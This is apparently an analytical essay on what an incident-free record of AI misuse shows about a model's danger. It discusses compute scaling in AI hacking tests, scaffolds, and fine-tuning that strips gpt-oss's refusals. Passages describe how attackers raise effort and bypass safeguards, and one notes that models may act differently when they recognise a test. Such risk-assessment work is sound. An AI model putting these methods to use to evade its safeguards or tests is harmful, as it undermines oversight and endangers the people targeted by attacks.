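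The same two authors describe a precedent from computer security in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human can match. Defenders used them too, and systems became better protected.

AI has been used widely enough to give incidents many chances to occur. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, counts two million open models on Hugging Face and says that open models do about a third of the world's AI work. Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who blogs as antirez, adds that by the time an open model comes out, people have been using similarly capable closed models for a while. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, finds that incidents have become rarer relative to use.

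The argument is that if these models made catastrophe easy, one of their many users would have caused one by now. This has real force, but how much depends on how many users attempted the harm in question. Suppose a model has a hundred million users and one in a thousand tries to commit fraud with it. Even if each of those 100,000 attempts had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a noticed incident, the likelihood ratio of a clean record would be about 0.00005. Now suppose that one user in ten million makes a serious attempt at a biological weapon. If each of those ten attempts has a 1% chance of success, the ratio is 0.90, and a 20% estimate falls only to about 18%. The other 99,999,990 users add no evidence, because they would have left the record clean whatever the model could do.

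A clean record under wide use is strong evidence about harms that many people attempt, because those harms tend to appear once a model makes them possible. Lambert himself says open image models passed this point long ago, because they let people make sexual deepfakes of others without consent. If an open text model had made some equally tempting harm equally easy, its record would probably not be clean.

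Wide use without incident is much weaker evidence of safety from harms that few people can attempt. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that because no AI-enabled biological attack has happened, intelligent people still can't agree how worried to be. Lambert finds some reassurance in the cost of running very large models. He guesses that one the size of Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had offered only to selected partners, might need about a hundred high-end chips at $10,000 a day, so far fewer people could run it than download it. That lowers the immediate risk, but it also means fewer attempts, so a clean record for such a model would be weaker evidence.

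The history of open-weight releases also covers many different models, and the newest and most capable have the shortest records. GPT-2's clean record shows almost nothing about what a 2026 model can do. The false alarms are better evidence about the judgement of the people who raised them. If the experts behind the 20% prior also expected disaster from GPT-2, an observer has reason to start with a lower prior. But a list of false alarms leaves out the warnings that came true, such as those about deepfakes. Lambert accepted in April that the danger to computer security was more tangible than the earlier fears, and by October he thought it had started to materialise.

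Sanfilippo's point about earlier closed models helps only partly, because people can run an open-weight version without the closed model's filters and so may make attempts that the closed model never faced.

The bug-finding tools do not have a clean record. Kapoor and Narayanan say that earlier changes in computer security were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The precedent shows that defenders can adapt to a dangerous tool, which is a different reason for optimism from a clean record. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect schools, hospitals and other poorly defended organisations to be at real risk from AI.

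The falling number of incidents per use is harder to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that under-reporting dominates the news-based part of its data, because individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. Some of its other figures err in the opposite direction, because companies find more abuse as they invest in looking for it. Mengesha and colleagues also found an improvement in their self-harm case. They estimate that the relevant conversations tripled to about 12 million from 2024 to 2025, while those with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harmful share fell by nearly half. But they could not establish a trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams using the same method. Attackers don't declare what they are doing and failed attacks go unreported, so the data are poorest for deliberate misuse, where the number of attempts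 matters most.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander adds that even without a small biological attack as a warning, hacking alone would get people's attention. It may well, since many people attempt it. A run of AI-assisted break-ins would show that models had become more capable and that criminals were using them. But it would add no attempts to the record on biological weapons, so that record would remain uninformative.

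The companies disagree less than they appear to in public. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends releasing systems step by step, partly because the company learns about misuse from real-world use. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that rigorous testing before release should settle whether open models pose a greater risk. By Kaur's calculations, skilled testing is more informative about rare harms than larger benchmarks or longer waits. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign would then lower the estimated chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 2.7%, about as much as 2,200 clean amateur attempts would. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and warns that a failed campaign is weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when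 it recognises a test.

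## What an unchanged model does when more computation is spent on it

An attacker who fails with a model can try again with the same model and tools and let it run longer. This takes money but no new skill, so it is the easiest way to increase effort. Longer runs did little for hacking until late 2025, because models mostly lost track of the task, but newer models can use the extra time.

Testers usually measure this computation in *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A *token budget* is the maximum number of tokens a model may use on one task. Token use rises quickly when a model works with tools, because the model rereads much of its earlier work at every step.

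### One long run or many short ones

An operator can spend a compute budget *serially*, on one long run in which the model acts, looks at the result and corrects its mistakes, or *in parallel*, on several shorter runs that each start afresh.

Running a model many times in parallel raises the chance that at least one run succeeds. A model that succeeds in 5% of runs has a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty independent runs. If each run costs $10, a success costs $200 on average. So a low success rate is not very reassuring when runs are cheap and failed ones don't harm the attacker. But the attacker needs to know which run worked. That is obvious after a break-in, but one correct answer may be hard to identify among twenty plausible ones.

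A model needs longer runs for longer tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, worked out the total token budget above which ten short runs did better than one long one. It was about 23,000 tokens for health questions but 23 to 30 million for realistic software engineering problems, where a run that stopped much earlier had rarely got far enough to be worth repeating.

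### Larger budgets in tests of hacking

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, published tests of how much a model's compute budget affects its hacking performance. Each gave its own private hacking exercises to models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used software that condensed earlier work so that the models could continue. Typical tests at the time allowed a tenth as much or less.

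According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the success rates precisely, and AISI could not exactly separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

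AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability*, expressed the effect as a *time horizon*, which in this study means how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes with 80% reliability. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per hacking task raised one frontier model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models at the time, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, since the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described the suite earlier in the year.

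This seems to be because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens a model used to succeed with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In a simulated attack on a company network called The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with a budget below 30 million tokens.

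Success is only loosely related to the amount of computation spent, and newer models can need much less of it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes six tasks of more than eight hours, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had only 2.5 million tokens each. It solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth every time once the testers removed the limit. AISI keeps the low limit so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that the results understate what the models can do.

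When McFadyen and colleagues examined five models' runs on The Last Ones, three were still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens, so the runs did not show where those models' progress would end. The oldest model had stalled early, and the newest, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the attack. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had still been improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with more.

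By December, AISI had a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At least half of that model's runs would have failed under a limit of 50 million tokens, which was generous by the standards of March.

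The test was easier than a real attack because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The older GPT-5.6 Sol still failed every time, so a large budget alone was not enough.

### What small attempts leave untested

If each of the hundred amateurs at the chat window used 100,000 tokens, together they used 10 million, a third of the smallest budget with which any model finished The Last Ones. If their target was about as hard as The Last Ones, their failures are almost no evidence about whether the model could have done the job. One person with a suitable scaffold and a few hundred dollars could use more tokens on a single attempt than all hundred amateurs used together.

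A minimum amount of computation per run works like the threshold in reliability engineering. If an attack needs 30 million tokens in a single run, a hundred runs of 10 million tokens each will probably all fail, even though they total a billion tokens.

Raising the token budget can change the likelihood ratio greatly. Suppose a dangerous model never completes a certain attack within 10 million tokens but completes it in 30% of runs at 50 million. An observer who starts with a 20% estimate of danger should keep that estimate after two hundred failed runs at 10 million tokens, but lower it to 4% after five failed runs at 50 million.

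Past some length, though, continuing a run is no better than starting again. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, measured this on fourteen open-ended problems, such as making code run faster, where a program could score each intermediate solution. They gave four AI agents five sessions per problem, each of up to 100 million tokens, and rated the best solution so far on the Elo scale used in chess.

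The baseline for comparing the agents was the simplest possible strategy, which is to make many independent attempts and keep the best. If one side makes n attempts and the other makes m, all equally good on average, each attempt is equally likely to be the best. The side with n attempts therefore wins with probability n/(n + m), a lead of 400 × log₁₀(n/m) Elo points. Making ten times as many attempts gives a lead of exactly 400 points, whatever the problem.

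At first, several agents gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so they were building usefully on their earlier work. Later, all of them gained less, and the operator would have done better to start again. On one packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355.

If attacks behave like this, a record's strength depends first on whether the attempts were long enough, and then on how many there were. The right length varies with the model and the task. In the programming competitions that Liu and colleagues studied, the best human contestants kept improving faster than the 400-point rate and overtook the agents within days. So an expert who learns from a model's failures and redirects it might get past the point where the model alone would stall.

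Even for published tests, outsiders often can't tell how large the attempts were. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 documents reporting results on five well-known benchmarks, and 42 of the documents gave no token limit.

### How cheaper tokens raise effort

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about five- to tenfold a year. An attacker who spends the same $10 every year therefore buys more effort each time.

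AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds at 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the tokens double. If 50 million tokens cost $10 today and the price falls fivefold in a year, $10 will then buy 250 million tokens, and the success rate will be about 43%. A tenfold fall would take it to about 48%. If success keeps rising logarithmically with tokens, a steady percentage fall in price adds roughly the same number of points every year until the gains level off, even if nobody spends more or learns anything.

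For an unchanged model, five- to tenfold is probably too fast. Much of the fall comes from new models that do the same work for less. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with its successor, but that did not make the older model any cheaper to run. Savings on a fixed model have to come from cheaper hardware, more efficient software for running it, or a price cut by the company that sells it. Anyone estimating how quickly one model's record goes stale should use the slower rate. Anyone worried about the harm itself, whichever model causes it, should count the cheaper successors too. Prices already vary enormously, from about $85 for a 100-million-token run with two Anthropic models to $1.19 with a less capable open-weight one, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

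Because the success rate rises with the logarithm of the tokens spent, each equal gain multiplies the attacker's cost. In AISI's illustration, going from 30% to 50% would take about 13 times as many tokens, or $130 a run, and going from 50% to 70% would take 13 times as many again, or about $1,700. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, the cost per success fell at first as the budget grew and then rose, because the extra tokens increasingly went to runs in which the model had already made a fatal mistake. An attacker trying to limit costs would stop each run near the budget with the lowest cost per success and start a new one.

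The smooth curve is also an average over many tasks. The success rate on a particular long attack may stay near zero through several doublings of computation and then climb quickly, so an observer can't judge the danger of that attack from the average.

### Where more computation stops helping

Older models often stop doing useful work long before they run out of tokens. AISI's testers had seen them lose track of their progress and fail to recover from errors, so a larger budget did little to improve their results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the two oldest of McFadyen and colleagues' six models also levelled off at smaller budgets than most of the newer ones. Once testers have seen a model level off, its failures at a modest budget are decent evidence that it would also fail at larger ones, at least until somebody changes its scaffold or parameters.

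McFadyen and colleagues gave the six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow, using the same simple scaffold throughout. The table shows the average gains, which depended as much on the subject as on the model's age.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
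| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (health questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Both large averages combine very different results from different models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. Gains on software tasks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large, and TerminalBench scores were still rising slowly at the limit. HealthBench is the clear exception, since all six models levelled off within its usual budget, although the larger budget was more than 600 times as big.

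AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work. The model can quickly see whether a program runs or an attack gets into a computer, and then continue or try something else. McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of such feedback by telling models, in half of the runs, whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the success rate by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 without it. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, the feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success. Being told that an answer is wrong may not help much if the model can already run tests or has no better idea to try.

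Lack of a better idea may also be why some models stop improving on hard tasks. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes agents assigned to improve other AI models through further training. More tokens helped with the easier goals, but on harder ones the agents used the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one. An attacker whose model is stuck in this way needs a new approach and won't get one by buying more tokens for the old one.

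The difficulty of checking answers also limits what a model gains from parallel runs. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that they often produced a correct solution in one of several attempts but failed to choose it. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes a similar result from earlier research in a review of ways to measure ability. The share of problems that a model solved at least once kept growing over a ten-thousandfold increase in attempts. But where no program could check the answers, common ways of picking an answer, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

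### Harms with slow feedback

In hacking, a model can find out in seconds whether a piece of code works, but in work on biological weapons, a result may take days or weeks in a laboratory and requires materials and skilled labour as well as tokens. AISI expects extra computation to help less where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy. If so, as tokens get cheaper, a clean record on biological misuse should become outdated more slowly than one on hacking.

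There is little direct evidence for this. HealthBench tests medical advice to patients and clinicians, which is very different from laboratory work. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that the flat curve on HealthBench may come from their scaffold or the automatic grader rather than a real limit.

The parallel runs suggest that the models could produce better answers than the flat curve implies. When the researchers split the largest budget among ten separate runs, the share of health questions with at least one answer better than the study's median rose from 50% to 78%. Within a single run, models also often reached an above-median answer and then replaced it with a worse one. To benefit from the better answers, someone would have to recognise them.

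An expert biologist who asks for ten answers can sometimes tell which one is sound by reading them, while an amateur has to guess or try them all. In subjects without quick automatic checks, extra computation may therefore help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones. This advantage could shrink if models get better at judging answers. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks.

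Some biological work also happens on a computer, where a program can score a result at once, and more computation may help with that work as it does with hacking. Forecasters would do better to ask how quickly an attacker can check each step than to apply one growth rate to all of biology. For steps that need a laboratory, the number of experiments an attacker can run is probably a better measure of effort than the number of tokens used.

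## What new tools and retraining add after release

A model's record can go out of date even if nobody spends more on running the model. Other people can build better software around it or train it further, and the developer of an open-weight model can't stop them. A *post-training enhancement* is any improvement to a model's abilities made after its main training, whether by prompting, tools, a scaffold or fine-tuning. A skilled team may take months to develop one, but once it is published, an amateur may be able to copy it in an afternoon, so one free download can raise the effective effort of many attackers at once.

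### Measuring improvements in training computation

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on such enhancements and sorts them into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among many answers, and better data for fine-tuning.

Ten extra points on a mathematics test cannot be compared with ten extra points on a reading test, so Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into the training computation that would have produced it. If a developer trains a model with computation C and then enhances it, the *compute-equivalent gain* is C′/C, where C′ is the larger amount of training computation the developer would have needed to reach the same score without the enhancement.

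One example is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter language model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20 times. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model trained with 7 times as much computation, so the evidence there supports only a gain of more than 7 times. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

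Most of the enhancements in the review had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so these shares would be $500,000 and $5,000. Some enhancements also raise the cost of running the model. Picking the best of 100 answers had a gain above 26 on a mathematics test but made the model 200 times as expensive to run. None of these figures include the wages of the people who did the work.

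Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running their own experiments. Those results often came from the papers that introduced the enhancements, which are likely to show them at their best. The gains are also narrow. A calculator made Toolformer better at arithmetic, but it did not make the model comparable to GPT-3 overall. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned on human feedback, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and no gain on many other language tests.

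These numbers probably overstate how easily someone with a few thousand dollars could make a clean record almost worthless, because most of the models tested had few or no enhancements to begin with. Developers now add tools, careful fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning before release, so they have already made many of these gains. How quickly a record goes out of date depends on how much improvement they have left for others to make.

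### How much room OpenAI left in GPT-4

In 2024, METR tried to measure how much new tools and retraining add to GPT-4. It gave several versions of the model 195 tasks, such as writing small programs, repairing servers and researching questions on the web. The version that had only been through its main training completed 5% of them. OpenAI's own post-training raised this to 30%, about as large an improvement as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

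METR then added better tools and prompts, and trained a second model on nearly 9,000 human ratings to choose among eight possible actions at every step. These changes raised the success rate by eight points, to 38%. The rates before and after each had a margin of error of about six points, so the gain was not statistically significant. The true gain could have been anywhere from zero to about twice as large.

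METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has fine-tuned it well for working with tools. This is probably because the first round of such training teaches habits that nearly every task needs, such as following instructions and using a tool correctly, so later work has only narrower faults to fix. If so, estimates of how quickly an incident-free record goes out of date should count gains over the released model rather than the much larger gains that people can get from a raw model.

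There are reasons to expect more room for improvement than METR found. Developers train models for what customers want, and METR noted that abilities more relevant to serious threats might be further from anything OpenAI had worked on. METR could also fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and someone with access to the model's parameters might have done better.

### What $36 of computation bought

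Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent without help from experts or a stronger model. Their attacker had an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters and could use a high-end AI processor for eight hours, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker could do five things with that time: make repeated attempts, allow more steps per attempt, have the model rewrite its instructions after a failure, fine-tune the model on its own successful solutions, or have it redesign its scaffold.

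The tasks were puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students. Each hides a piece of text, so it is immediately clear whether the agent has succeeded. Wei and colleagues used 54 puzzles for preparation and 36 for the test. The original agent solved 58% of the test puzzles in a single attempt. Within the budget, the attacker raised that rate by more than 40%, to above 81%, or about eight more puzzles.

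That comparison overstates what the enhancements added, because it sets repeated attempts against a single one, and some of the gain came from trying again. However, rewriting the instructions after each failure worked better than the same number of unchanged attempts, so the agent was also using what it had learned. Fine-tuning on only 33 of the agent's own solutions improved its results on puzzles it had not seen. The test was small and easy, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that an attacker could get any of these gains with so few resources.

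How much an attacker can use these gains depends on whether the target can be reset. An attacker can reset a copy of a program on their own computer, so the hundredth attempt starts from the same state as the first, and nobody is watching. A live network can't be reset this way, because failed logins lock accounts and alert the defenders. Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker gets only one try at such a target and has to improve the agent beforehand. This preparation takes more computation, so with a small budget, most of the improvement was available only against targets the attacker could reset.

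A clean record on finding flaws in downloadable software should therefore go out of date faster than one on breaking into live networks. The difference is one of degree, because attackers can practise on a replica of the network first, or find a flaw on their own computer and use it elsewhere on the first attempt.

### How much difference a scaffold makes

The comparison in which one fixed model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 command-line tasks comes from research on AgentFlow. This system, by Hanzhi Liu and colleagues, automatically searches for better scaffolds. A model proposes a scaffold, tests it, diagnoses why it failed and proposes another. According to the *Daily Scholar Papers Report* (2026), a digest of new research, this search raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate on those tasks from 35.2% to 84.3% without changing the model.

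The effect is far larger than METR's, but much of it may come from a low starting score. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same model only a single command-line tool, and it passed 69.9% of a corrected version of the benchmark. The correction changed 28 of the 89 tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a good part of AgentFlow's gain only brought it level with a plain scaffold. The bottom of the 20–80% range likewise shows how badly a scaffold can waste a model's ability, so an attacker who already has a decent scaffold can't expect a fourfold gain.

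Wang and colleagues also criticise how researchers usually test automatic scaffold improvement. If researchers improve a scaffold on the same tasks they report results for, the gains may come from shortcuts specific to those tasks. Researchers also seldom check whether repeated attempts using the same amount of computation would have done as well. Wang and colleagues did not test AgentFlow, but they tested a similar method on three models. They used 45 tasks to improve the scaffolds, 10 more to choose the best version, and 34 new ones to test it. The average success rate was 63.2% both before and after the changes.

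Repeated attempts solved more tasks than improving the scaffold did. On the full benchmark, five independent attempts, with a reliable check to pick out a successful one, raised the share of tasks solved from 67.6% to 82.0%. Five rounds of scaffold improvement, judged in the same way, reached 79.0%.

The result was very different on unfamiliar computer games. Claude Opus 4.8 had to work out the rules of 25 games. It scored 43.3 out of 100 when it could only revise its play, and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its scaffold for each game. Wang and colleagues suggest that the games left more room for improvement, depended more on new tools and methods, and gave detailed feedback. An attack on an unusual system might have the same features, so a scaffold built for one target may add much more than a general-purpose one.

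Other tests on ordinary tasks mostly found modest gains. *HarnessFlow* (2026) reports that a scaffold found by automatic search beat a plain one by 10.9 points on average over six benchmarks, but beat Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by only 4.7. When *APEX-Accounting* (2026) moved eight models to a different scaffold for accounting work, their scores rose by 1.2 points on average, or 0.3 without one outlier.

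The gain also depends on the model. Among the seven models in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026), the middling ones gained most from improved scaffolds. The strongest were already near the top of the scale, while the weakest gained least despite having the most room to improve, because they often failed to use the new parts of the scaffold or drifted away from its instructions. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes a scaffold that trailed two others by eight or nine points with one model but led with another model. Testers therefore can't assume that a scaffold that didn't help one model won't help the next.

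*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* found that strong and weak models were about equally good at writing improvements to a model's scaffold. An attacker might therefore be able to use a modest open-weight model to improve the scaffold around a stronger closed one, without the closed model's developer seeing that work.

AgentFlow's most worrying result is that, with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, it found ten previously unknown flaws in the Chrome browser. Google confirmed all ten and rated two critical. A scaffold that had only learned the answers to a benchmark could not have found them. Riegler and colleagues report that the search used 192 processors for seven days. At the price Wei and colleagues used, that would cost about $145,000, which a criminal group might be able to afford but a hundred amateurs probably could not. A plain scaffold might have found some of the same flaws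 with as much computation, so it is hard to say how much the better scaffold contributed.

### Whether the ability belongs to the model or the tool

When a scaffold makes so much difference, the result may not reflect the model's ability at all. In an extreme case, Riegler and colleagues planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and searched for them with a pipeline built around a very small model (1.2 billion parameters). The pipeline found all nine in about four minutes on a laptop. Without the hand-made components, the model proved none of the flaws by crashing the program, and it identified the right line for two.

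Conventional analysis tools did almost all the work. The one finding that Riegler and colleagues credited to the model duplicated what another part of the pipeline had found. They had also revised the pipeline against these same nine flaws, so its perfect score does not predict how it would do on other software. The experiment does show that a single score for a model and its scaffold can make the model seem to have an ability it lacks. It can't show whether scaffolds matter more than models, because they tried only one size of model.

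One way to tell whether an ability comes from the scaffold or the model is to run a much weaker model in the same scaffold. If the results stay the same, the ability comes from the scaffold. If they get much worse, the scaffold was bringing out an ability the stronger model already had. Riegler and colleagues' pipeline is probably close to the first case. Demanding work is more often like the second, judging by how little the weakest models gained from better scaffolds.

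The answer affects what an observer should conclude from a first incident. If the tool, rather than the model, made the attack possible, the incident is weak evidence that the model is dangerous, because it could have happened with almost any model. q₀ would then be nearly as high as q₁ in the likelihood ratio. Withdrawing the model would also prevent little, since attackers could switch to another.

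If the scaffold brought out the model's own ability, the earlier clean record covered only attempts with worse scaffolds. Suppose the two hundred amateurs return for a second year with a free scaffold that raises each one's chance of success with a dangerous model from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. After the first clean year, the observer put the probability that the model is dangerous at 17%. The chance of an incident in the second year would be about 3% with the old tools but nearly 17% with the new ones, because an incident would now be almost certain if the model is dangerous.

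A new scaffold can also weaken many clean records at once, since it may work with every model that is good enough to use it. If ten models each go a year without an incident, but their attackers all used the same few tools, the ten records provide much less evidence than ten independent records would.

Riegler and colleagues accept that their own pipeline took months of work and specialist knowledge, so most attackers could not have built it. That barrier helps keep a record free of incidents only until somebody publishes a working tool. It also does little to stop states and organised criminals, who can hire specialists.

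Governments have already had to act without an agreed way to separate what a model contributes from what later methods add. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. Anthropic understood the order to be a response to a method of bypassing the models' safeguards, which essentially meant asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. It replied that the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them without a bypass. The government lifted the order in less than three weeks, after its researchers had tested the safeguards. Riegler and colleagues regard this as a dispute about measurement, because there was no shared way to say how much the method added to what was already available.

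### OpenAI's attempt to attack its own model first

The developer of an open-weight model has to find out before release what fine-tuning can add. OpenAI tried to do this for gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computation, though not enough to train such a model from scratch. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss as that attacker might, using OpenAI's own training methods.

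A further round of training easily brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero and left the model about as capable as before. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version scored above the estimate for human experts, a capability that the released model's behaviour had not revealed.

Wallace and colleagues also trained one version for biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and another for hacking, on 264 competition challenges. The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer and partly because it could browse the web. But it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and OpenAI's closed model o3 beat it on all but one of the company's own biology tests. The hacking scores hardly changed. No version got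 through any of the simulated networks without hints.

The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so retraining had no refusals to remove, and the browser seldom helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time or giving up on a promising approach too soon, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work through long tasks. This explanation fits METR's finding about GPT-4.

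This also helps explain why Wei and colleagues gained so much for $36 when OpenAI gained little with far greater resources. Wei and colleagues compared repeated attempts with a single one, while OpenAI's hacking scores already allowed twelve attempts per challenge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. They thought a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts on private copies of software, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

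OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that even after this training, the larger model did not reach the company's "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known threat. One serious attempt of this size is much better evidence than many failed attempts through a chat window.

The attempt was narrower than one might expect from its budget. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and that the hacking set had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple scaffolds and did not restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Their result is therefore fairly good evidence about what fine-tuning could add in 2025, but much weaker evidence about what later scaffolds could add to the same model.

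### How the forecasts have fared

Davidson and colleagues predicted in 2023 that cheap enhancements would keep making models more capable as researchers invented new ones and combined them, and this has happened. AgentFlow, for example, searches jointly over prompts, tools and the arrangement of several agents. With the prompt search switched off, success on the command-line tasks fell from 84.3% to 51.8%, a bigger drop than from switching off the search over either tools or agent arrangements. Prompts are also among the easiest parts of a scaffold to copy because they are only text.

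The 2023 review did not establish how large the combined gains would become. Later results don't support multiplying the separate compute-equivalent gains, which would give enormous numbers. A model that already has a good scaffold usually gains a few points from a better one.

METR's tentative view that a well-trained model is hard to improve dramatically has therefore held up fairly well for ordinary tasks, but it was a poor guide to how much later models would gain from more computation. METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, a plateau specific to that model and the scaffolds of the time. AISI found that models from 2025 were still improving with a hundred times as many tokens.

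The evidence suggests that an unchanged model makes small gains in most years and an occasional large one, perhaps when somebody builds a scaffold for a kind of task the developer never prepared the model for. A forecaster who assumes a steady gain of a few points a year may be right most of the time but miss the rare large jump, which is more likely than the small gains to lead to an incident after a long series of failed attempts.

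Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach OpenAI's "High" level. Eight months later, AgentFlow was finding critical flaws in Chrome with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. This shows how much a test with simple scaffolds could miss, but it does not settle the forecast, because Kimi K2.5 is not small and finding flaws is only part of carrying out an attack. The closer a released model is to a dangerous level, the less enhancement it needs to get there, which is why Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety margin.

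## Who tries: the number, skill and motives of attackers

Cheaper computation and better scaffolds let people achieve more with each attempt to misuse a model, but someone still has to make the attempt, and the people who try change from year to year.

A later period may bring more attackers, more skilled ones, or the same ones with stronger motives. For the observer who put the chance that a model was dangerous at 17% after two hundred amateurs had failed, the chance of an incident in the second year is about 3% if two hundred similar people try and about 11% if a thousand do. The old record is still useful here because the newcomers resemble the people it covers, so the observer only has to adjust for their number.

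If ten experts join the two hundred amateurs, the chance rises to about 9%, although the number of attackers has grown by only 5%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the observer's guess that an expert has a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding against a dangerous model. No expert took part in the first year, so the record provides no evidence for or against that guess.

Stronger motives can lead the same people to make more attempts or put more effort into each one. If each of the two hundred amateurs makes five separate attempts instead of one, the chance is again about 11%. But if each puts five times as much effort into a single attempt, the first year may be a poor guide because it included no attempts of that size.

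Motives can also change suddenly, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Combs (2026) writes in *FBI working with private sector and US allies* that technology analysts have reported a sharp rise in Iranian-backed cyberattacks on the United States since the US and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. A forecaster who tracked only AI models and their tools would have had no warning of this rise.

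### Attackers who see no reason to use AI

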